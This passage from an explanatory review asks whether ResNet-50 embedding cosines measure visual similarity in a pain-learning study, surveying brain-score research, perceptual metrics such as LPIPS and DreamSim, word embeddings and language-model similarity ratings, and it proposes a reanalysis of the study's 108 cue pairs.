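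They say such a gap could arise because a network has "the right features in the wrong proportions". Suppose two networks both detect edges at every angle, but the first has equal numbers of detectors for each angle, while most of the second's detectors are for vertical edges. A regression can correct the imbalance. Without it, the second network will exaggerate differences in vertical edges between pictures.

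Fitting improved trained networks much more than random ones. Training on ImageNet therefore seems to produce useful features, but not in the proportions found in IT. The re-weighting experiments with people's ratings of photographs suggested something similar.

Most of the trained networks also matched IT much less well in their final layers. Storrs and colleagues suggest this is because the training target contains only the correct label, with no information about how similar objects are to each other. The pain study probably took its embeddings from the end of ResNet-50. If so, it may have used a part of the network less suited to comparing objects than the layers before it.

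### Evidence from early vision

The same experiment supports the claim about early vision better than the 2018 recordings do. After training and fitting, ResNet-50 was one of five networks that predicted the similarities in human V1 about as well as other people's brains did.

But this result used all of ResNet-50's layers, with weights learned from V1, so it doesn't show that the cosine at any one layer measures similarity as V1 represents it. Before fitting, there was no sign that earlier layers resembled V1 and later layers resembled IT. The best-matching layer was on average 59% of the way through the network for V1 and 56% for IT. After fitting, it was 48% for V1 and 70% for IT, which is closer to the expected order.

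Even a perfect copy of V1 might be a poor guide to how alike things look. One person's V1 similarities had an average correlation of .38 with the group's V1 similarities, and the same was true for IT. The correlation across the two areas was only .16. Two pictures can therefore be alike in V1 and different in IT, so a network has to match a particular area rather than the brain in general. If the pain researchers wanted a measure of early visual processing, they would still have to show that people notice V1 similarity when they compare a dog with a cow.

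The results also complicate the pain study's emphasis on architecture. Architecture matters, because untrained networks with random weights and the same architectures explained some of the variance in IT, but much of the final score came from training and fitting. After Storrs and colleagues had trained and fitted the nine networks, the networks differed from each other no more than people did.

### Better classifiers stopped being better models of IT

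Early results suggested that networks would become better models of the brain as they became better at recognising objects. Across the networks in early Brain-Score work, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of .92 with how well a network predicted IT recordings, although the relation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the relation had since reversed. They first tested 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website. In all three sets, the most accurate recent networks predicted the recordings less well than some older ones.

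They then tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey viewed 14 pictures, with its gaze directed to many points on each, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made the neurons respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, whereas the best-fitting units in a highly accurate ResNet responded strongly to the background. These recordings covered few pictures and came from areas chosen for their response to faces, so alone they would be weak evidence about IT as a whole. The result is more convincing because they agree with the three earlier sets.

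In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), the match between networks and Brain-Score's neural recordings improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that peak, networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. ResNet-50, at about 77% accuracy, is a little past the peak.

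Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. More training data and computation improved the match up to a point, after which it levelled off rather than declined. Increasing network size helped less than adding data.

The difference may come from the choice of networks. Gokce and colleagues based their curves on networks whose amount of training data, size and computation they varied systematically, whereas Linsley and colleagues' networks also differed in many other ways. Both groups agree that improving a network's object recognition no longer reliably makes it a better model of the visual system. Storrs and colleagues had also found no significant relation between ImageNet accuracy and the match with human IT, though they tested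 only nine networks, too few to rule one out.

The largest gains in Gokce and colleagues' study came from fitting the regression to more brain recordings. Each doubling of the recordings raised the brain score by roughly the same amount. The network itself didn't change, so its cosines wouldn't have changed either, and a higher score of this kind isn't evidence that they measure similarity any better.

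Training on human judgements did improve the match with IT. Linsley and colleagues collected maps of the parts of pictures that people considered important for recognising an object, and trained six networks to rely on the same parts while learning to label ImageNet. These "harmonized" networks predicted the neurons in the new recordings significantly better than any of the 135 others. Brain responses and human perception are therefore related, but this experiment used human data to improve a brain model. To choose a measure of perceived similarity by its brain score, we would need networks that match the brain better to also predict people's similarity judgements better.

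### Do networks with better brain scores agree better with people?

In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) checked whether the networks that predicted brain recordings well also behaved like people. Across the 80 networks with a full set of Brain-Score results, the average correlation between the different measures was only about .2.

They also included the odd-one-out test on photographs from THINGS. This test uses the cosines between embeddings, and it is the closest of their measures to the comparison in the pain study. Networks that did better on it tended to have better scores for V1, but the relation to scores for IT or for other kinds of behaviour was weaker. This is surprising because people's choices in THINGS depend partly on meaning, which one would expect to relate more to IT than to V1.

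The result is too uncertain to show that a good V1 score makes a network a good measure of similarity. Only 42 networks had scores on every measure, and 13 of those were versions of one design, MobileNetV2. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The data also don't support the assumption that a network with a high brain score will have cosine similarities that match people's judgements.

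Comparing different versions of ResNet-50 makes the same problem easier to see. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) gives these scores for predicting brain responses:

| Version of ResNet-50 | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | .296 |
| Trained without labels (DINO) | .295 |
| Trained on pictures with captions (CLIP) | .293 |
| Trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pictures | .312 |
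| Random weights | .226 |

The first three brain scores are almost identical, but the caption-trained version was better at choosing the odd one out in Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, especially after a transformation learned from people's choices was applied. CLIP can also connect some printed words with pictures, which the standard network has no way of learning. The brain scores don't reveal these differences, which matter a great deal for the pain study's materials. A network with random weights still reached about three-quarters of the standard network's score, so a fairly high score needn't depend on anything the network learned about objects.

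### Are these networks models of human vision?

Researchers disagree about what the predictions mean. Gokce and colleagues call networks trained on tasks such as object recognition the leading computer models of the sensory cortex. The case for this view is strong if the aim is to predict responses to new pictures, which these networks do for both monkeys and people and with several recording methods. Storrs and colleagues also found that, after fitting, three of their nine networks predicted human IT about as well as other people's brains did.

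The Brain-Score team (Schrimpf et al., 2020) accepts that no single test is enough and argues for combining experiments from many laboratories, so that a successful model has to explain a whole area of ability such as vision. A network could then fail on one experiment and still be the best available model, but researchers would eventually have to address that failure.

Critics reply that more tests of the same kind won't solve the main problem, which is that prediction is only a correlation. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together. A neuron may respond to the shape of a cat while a network responds to its fur, and the network will still predict the neuron's response well because nearly every cat has both. A controlled experiment separates the two, as Geirhos and colleagues did with images of a cat with an elephant's skin. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (*Only Brains Align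 with Brains*, 2026) note that researchers rarely test claims about brain-like networks this rigorously.

Model metamers show that a network can give a high similarity score to two images that people see as different. To make one, researchers start with any image and change it until a layer of the network computes almost the same values for it as for a chosen photograph. The cosine between the two at that layer is then close to 1, even if people can't recognise the object in the altered image. Linsley and colleagues (2025) list metamers among the features of human perception that networks trained on tasks still have trouble reproducing. High scores on ordinary photographs can't rule out such failures, because metamers can look nothing like a photograph.

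Which network ranks as most brain-like also depends on how researchers combine the tests. Ahlert and colleagues found that the two networks with the best overall Brain-Scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain recordings. Their high overall positions came from their behaviour scores, which varied more and so had more influence on the average. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks on the tests instead of its raw scores, the new order had a correlation of only .47 with the old one.

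Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with brain scans from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video without labels, scored best. But for most brain areas, several very different networks did about equally well, including a version of CLIP based on ResNet-50. With a fitted regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's did, so this measure could hardly distinguish between those networks. The best networks did not reach that level in the comparison without fitting.

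They therefore proposed a stricter test. Activity in one person's V4 predicts another person's V4 well and other areas to different degrees. For example, it might score .6 for V4, .4 for IT and .3 for V1. A network layer that scores .6 for all three predicts V4 equally well but doesn't reproduce V4's relation to the other areas. These patterns of scores were very stable from person to person, and even the top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them.

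In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed a trained network's weights in small steps, choosing directions that hardly affected its answers and correcting any drift along the way. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, this produced internal representations that differed more from the original than those of separately trained networks with other designs. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but differ in which pictures they represent as similar, so recognition accuracy doesn't show which of them resembles the brain.

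Höfling and colleagues suggest that conventional scores may be enough to choose a network for predicting brain responses, but that claiming the network works like the visual system requires stronger evidence. The pain study used ResNet-50 for a different purpose, to measure how alike pictures look to people. Brain scores don't test how well a network does this, so the choice of ResNet-50 needs further support even if the critics are wrong about human vision.

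### Where ResNet-50 stands now

ResNet-50 is still common in this research, but it is no longer the obvious choice for matching the brain. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-tiny had the highest score on Brain-Score's brain recordings in January 2025. ConvNeXt-tiny is about the same size as ResNet-50, with 28.6 million weights compared with 25.6 million.

A network with a higher brain score wouldn't necessarily have given the pain researchers a better measure. In Gokce and colleagues' study, vision transformers with enough training could score higher than CORnet-S, one of the three most brain-like networks of 2018. Yet the ImageNet-trained vision transformers in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison agreed poorly with people's similarity ratings before any adjustment, even though every picture was a photograph.

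## How can visual and conceptual similarity be measured separately?

To find out whether people in the pain study judged the cues by looks or by meaning, researchers need separate measures of visual and conceptual similarity, each reflecting as little of the other as possible. A network's match to the brain can't show which they used.

### The answer depends on the question

Whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle depends on whether colour or shape counts. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) use this example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to explain why similarity is hard to measure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means little unless one adds in what respect, and the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took up the same problem in 1993. Tversky argued in 1977 that judged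 similarity, unlike distance, need not be the same in both directions.

Participants can also choose which respect to attend to, as those in the pain study had to. Asking different people different questions avoids this.

In *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, 1,185 people read pairs of object names and rated how alike the objects look. Another 1,600 people each listed facts about a single object, such as "used to style hair" for a comb. The researchers removed facts about form or colour and measured conceptual similarity as the cosine between the remaining lists. By these measures, a hairdryer looks like a gun but is conceptually similar to a comb.

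The researchers kept 40 of their initial 80 objects, partly to make appearance and meaning vary independently. The two measures were almost uncorrelated only because of this selection. The pain study's six objects are much less suitable for separating the two, because its animals all look more like each other than like any vehicle. Including a snake would have helped, since it is an animal with roughly the outline of a train.

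The question also affected brain activity. Sixteen other people read the 40 names in a scanner and answered questions about either appearance ("is the object angular?") or meaning ("is the object a tool?"). Activity in the lateral occipital cortex, which processes visual form, reflected visual similarity only during the questions about appearance, while activity in the parahippocampal cortex reflected conceptual similarity only during the questions about meaning. Activity in the perirhinal cortex reflected both kinds of similarity during both types of question.

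These visual ratings describe objects as people remember them, so they can't show whether a particular drawing of a dog looks like a particular cartoon dog. The pain study's cues would need ratings of the actual pictures. Raters would still know that both pictures show dogs, which is one reason to use an automatic measure as well.

### Pixels, edges and network layers

The simplest automatic measures compare colours. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the difference between two pictures' average colours as its low-level measure. Other measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, but their results can differ greatly from what people see. For example, blurring a photograph changes its pixel values relatively little, even though it looks very different.

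Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements to test such measures. In the main task, people saw a 64-pixel-wide patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the one closer to the original. The researchers used small patches partly to limit the influence of meaning. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people's choices, where guessing would give 50%.

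| Measure | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Colour values at each position | 63.2% |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 63.1% |
| FSIM | Edge-like features | 63.8% |
| VGG | Features from several layers | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet | Features from several layers | 68.6% |
| AlexNet | Features from several layers | 68.9% |
| Another person | | 73.9% |

The last row is there for comparison, and a program can score above it. If four out of five people choose the same version, a program that also chooses it gets 80% credit, while a randomly chosen person would get .8² + .2², or 68%, on average.

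Zhang and colleagues turned the network features into a metric called LPIPS. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales each picture's list of channel values to length 1, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a learned weight and adds up the squares. It averages these sums over all positions, then adds the averages from several layers.

If every weight is 1, this is cosine similarity in another form. For two lists whose squared entries each sum to 1, the squared differences add up to 2 × (1 − cosine). For example, the lists (.6, .8) and (.8, .6) have a cosine of .96, and their squared differences add up to .08.

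Learning the weights from people's choices improved 11 of 12 scores on the output of real image-processing software, by about one percentage point on average. Retraining the whole network on the same choices made it transfer less well to that output.

The label "low-level" fits LPIPS better than it fits ResNet-50's pooled output, although researchers use such labels loosely. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats the dataset behind LPIPS as a test of low-level similarity, whereas *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* classes LPIPS as mid-level. LPIPS is poorly suited to the pain study's cues because it compares the same position in both pictures, so a cartoon dog facing left and a photographed dog facing right would differ almost everywhere.

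It is also unclear whether a better classifier makes a better perceptual metric. Among the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, better classifiers tended to agree more with human judgements (a correlation of .64). But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that the relation can be negative. It proposes a measure based on predicting pixels from their neighbours, without a deep network.

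### Metrics that compare whole pictures

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue that metrics based on pixels and patches miss similarities in layout, pose and content. They made sets of three synthetic images that varied in properties such as perspective, colour and the number of items, and asked people which of two images was more like the third. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), the researchers used about 20,000 of these sets to adjust embeddings from several existing networks. DreamSim's distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their adjusted embeddings.

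DreamSim suits whole pictures better than LPIPS does, but its scores also depend more on meaning. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, a thesis on the metric, reports that DreamSim focuses heavily on foreground objects and semantic content, while remaining sensitive to colour and layout. *DiffSim* (2024) criticises the cosine similarities of CLIP and DINO, two of the networks that DreamSim builds on, for emphasising an object's category over the details of its appearance. So if DreamSim predicted the pain study's similarity ratings well, that would not show that participants had judged by appearance.

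Even DreamSim, a metric trained on human choices, can predict one person's judgements poorly. In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, versions of DreamSim adapted to single participants correlated with those participants' judgements at .314 on average, and at .377 when the researchers added a model of brain responses. One person's ratings are noisier than a group median, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the pain study's .21.

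Another solution is to specify the kind of similarity in a text prompt. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) introduces a metric that takes such a prompt along with the pictures. On the paper's odd-one-out test, LPIPS scored 46.2% and DreamSim 50.5%, while two general models that accept both text and pictures, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.6% and 62.0%. DreamSim and GPT-5.4 were closer on a set of two-choice tests using the output of image software, scoring 72.9% and 77.9%.

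One could ask such a model to compare only the outlines of two cues, but recognising the dog might still affect its answer. A good test would include pairs such as the gun and the hairdryer, which look alike but differ in meaning.

### When a late layer counts as "visual"

Like the pain study, *Assessing creativity independently of language* (Becker and Cabeza, 2022) uses a network trained on object labels to measure visual similarity. It introduces 121 picture puzzles in which people see two objects and have to find a third that connects them. For a corset and a stopwatch, the answer is an hourglass, which has the shape of the corset and measures time like the stopwatch.

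A check of the puzzles used AlexNet's penultimate layer to measure visual similarity and word embeddings to measure conceptual similarity. Visual similarity to the answer averaged .61 for objects chosen for their looks and .53 for those chosen for their meaning. Conceptual similarity averaged .41 for the first group and .46 for the second. Both differences were statistically reliable.

The differences were also small compared with the variation between puzzles. If they follow a bell curve, the reported test statistics imply that AlexNet favoured the visually chosen object in only about six out of ten puzzles, and that the word embeddings favoured the conceptually chosen object in slightly fewer than two thirds. Such measures are good enough to check a set of materials on average, but they would misjudge many single pairs. Becker and Cabeza call the layer "convolutional" in one sentence and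 "fully connected" in another, so it is unclear which they used, though the pain study gives even less detail about its layer.

### Measuring meaning with words

Word embeddings are the usual automatic measure of meaning, but they also contain some information about appearance. In the study of hairdryers and combs, word2vec similarities correlated with the conceptual measure (tau-a = .11) and, more weakly, with the visual ratings (tau-a = .04). The gun and the hairdryer shared none of the listed features, so their conceptual similarity was 0, but their word2vec similarity was .16. A model trained on text can learn about appearance because people often write about what things look like.

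*Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) tested how well words predict people's similarity ratings of the photographs in Peterson and colleagues' six image sets. One measure compared word embeddings of the photographs' labels. Another used BERT, a language model, to compare descriptions written by 328 people. The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six sets except in the last column.

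| Measure | Unadjusted | Re-weighted, new photographs | Re-weighted, mixed set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label or not | 31% | not reported | not reported |
| Image network | 37% | 49% | 54% |
| Written descriptions | 23% | 46% | 62% |
| Word embeddings of labels | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| Labels and descriptions together | not reported | 66% | 76% |

After re-weighting, the name of the object predicted the ratings better than the photograph's embedding did. Even simply treating two photographs as alike if they had the same label explained the ratings almost as well as the unadjusted image network did. Because people had seen the photographs and could have judged by appearance, these results suggest that meaning strongly influences similarity ratings of familiar objects. They don't prove it, because a label such as "tiger" also gives a language model some information about stripes.

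Marjieh and colleagues suggest using the image network and the word embeddings together to separate visual from conceptual similarity. They looked at pairs where the two models' predictions differed most, and had the impression that people relied on surface features for unfamiliar objects and neglected them for familiar ones. If so, people would neglect the surface features of dogs and cars, but a later study would have to test this impression, which came from examples.

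*Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) made a larger comparison, covering 611 pretrained models for images, sound and video. Measures based on language generally predicted human similarity judgements better than the pretrained networks, and combining the two worked best. The combination's advantage shows that each contains information the other lacks, but the advantage was fairly small, so much of what they predict is the same.

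Researchers have also used networks to predict perceived similarity through dimensions that people can interpret. They started with 49 dimensions learned from 1.46 million odd-one-out choices about photographs in THINGS. A linear model predicts a new photograph's value on each dimension from a network's activations. To score the similarity of two photographs, the program combines them with possible third photographs and calculates how often people would pick the third as the odd one out.

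Combining eight networks gave correlations of up to .90 with people's similarity judgements for varied sets of new photographs, but at most .54 for sets containing only one kind of object, such as furniture. This method predicts overall similarity, so even an accurate prediction doesn't show how much of the similarity is visual and how much is conceptual. One could estimate visual similarity by recalculating the scores using only dimensions such as colour and roundness, although some dimensions mix appearance and meaning.

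### Asking a model to rate the pairs

A model that accepts words and pictures can also do the rating task itself. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, gave language models a task that eight people had also done, which was to rate how related 67 object names were to each other. GPT-5-mini's average ratings had a rank correlation of .78 with the people's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a rank correlation of .77. Both models were released in 2025.

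The researchers then compared ratings of pictures for 55 of the objects. They based the human similarities on the odd-one-out choices from THINGS.

| Compared with people's similarities for pictures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rating the object names | .75 |
| People, rating the object names | .73 |
| GPT-5-mini, rating photographs from THINGS | .69 |
| AlexNet trained on Ecoset, a more natural selection of objects | .56 |
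| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | .43 |

People's ratings of words agreed closely with other people's choices about pictures, as expected if both groups judged mainly by meaning. GPT-5-mini also predicted these choices better when it rated only the names. Most of the models improved when they first described each picture and then rated their own descriptions.

However, the AlexNet trained on Ecoset correlated at .57 with ratings of the names by people who had seen no pictures. A network that processes only pictures can therefore predict judgements about meaning fairly well, because things with related meanings often look alike. A strong correlation between ResNet-50 and the pain study's ratings would also have left it unclear whether those ratings reflected visual or conceptual similarity.

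Models cannot yet replace a group of participants. GPT-5-mini gave nearly the same ratings each time it simulated a new participant. Its agreement score was about .95, compared with .49 among the eight people. Ogg and colleagues conclude that no model both matched people's average ratings well and reproduced the differences between them.

### Reanalysing the pain study's 108 pairs

The pain researchers could use these methods on their existing data. They would first identify which layer they used to calculate the published cosines. If nobody recorded it, they could calculate the cosines from each possible layer and check which ones reproduce the correlation of .21.

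Next, the researchers would compare cosine similarities from early and late layers with the ratings, one format at a time. They could also use pixel distance, LPIPS and DreamSim. They should report the results for every layer they test to avoid selecting the one that gives the most convenient answer.

| Result within each format | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Late layers predict the ratings well for drawings and photographs | Mixing the formats hid much of what the embedding contains |
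| Late layers predict them well for drawings only | The network fails to relate cartoons to photographs |
| Early layers do as well as late ones | Simple visual features are enough to separate these six objects |
| Every layer does badly, even for drawings | The embedding lacks what people used, or the cosine misses it |
| Any layer does well for written words | Chance resemblances between letter shapes and cartoons |

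A format model would then test how much the style of the cues matters. It could predict the highest similarity for drawings, less for photographs and the least for words. Each format has equal numbers of same-category and different-category pairs, so the format model is uncorrelated with the category model and the two explain separate variance. If format predicts the cosines but not the ratings, the network responded to a difference that people ignored. If it predicts both, people also paid some attention to style.

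A language-trained model would add finer differences in meaning, such as whether a horse is closer to a cow than to a dog. It should use word embeddings of the objects' names, because CLIP's image embedding would mix visual appearance with the spelling of the written cues. The six objects form only 15 pairs, so the data can't distinguish well between language models.

The researchers could then divide the explained variance between looks and meaning. What a visual measure adds to category is the variance explained by both together minus the variance explained by category alone. For two predictors,

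variance explained by both = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a and b are their correlations with the ratings and c is their correlation with each other. Here a is .83 for category and b is .21 for ResNet-50, but the study doesn't report c. If c is 0, ResNet-50 adds about 4% of the variance to the 69% that category explains. If c is .25, it adds practically nothing, because everything it predicts is already in the category model. The published correlations are compatible with either.

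Statistics alone can't attribute the variance that both measures explain to either visual or conceptual similarity. The written words help separate the two, because they share a category with some of the cartoons without looking like them. For pictures, the researchers would need new cues that look alike but differ in meaning.

New ratings of the existing pairs would also help. One group could judge only how alike the two images look, and another only how related the things they represent are. The first group's ratings would show which network layers, if any, measure visual similarity across these formats. If none did, the original .21 could not show whether people had judged by looks. If the pain study's participants agreed much more closely with the second group than with the first, that would be direct evidence that they had judged by meaning.

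The last step is to test how visual and conceptual similarity each relate to pain. The visual score described earlier compares each new cue with a person's high-pain and low-pain cartoons, and the researchers would add a corresponding score for meaning. Participants had learned with different cartoons, so a drawing of a cow may have resembled one person's high-pain cartoon more than another's, even if both people had learned to associate animals with more pain. The researchers could therefore study the effect of visual similarity while category stays the same.

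If only the conceptual similarity score predicts pain, the study's account of conceptual generalization becomes stronger. If only the visual score does, the effect probably spread through visual resemblance, regardless of how people rated similarity. Both could matter, since Koban and colleagues found in 2018 that pain can vary with either kind of similarity. If neither score predicts pain, the data may be too limited, since even the original cartoons changed felt pain very little.
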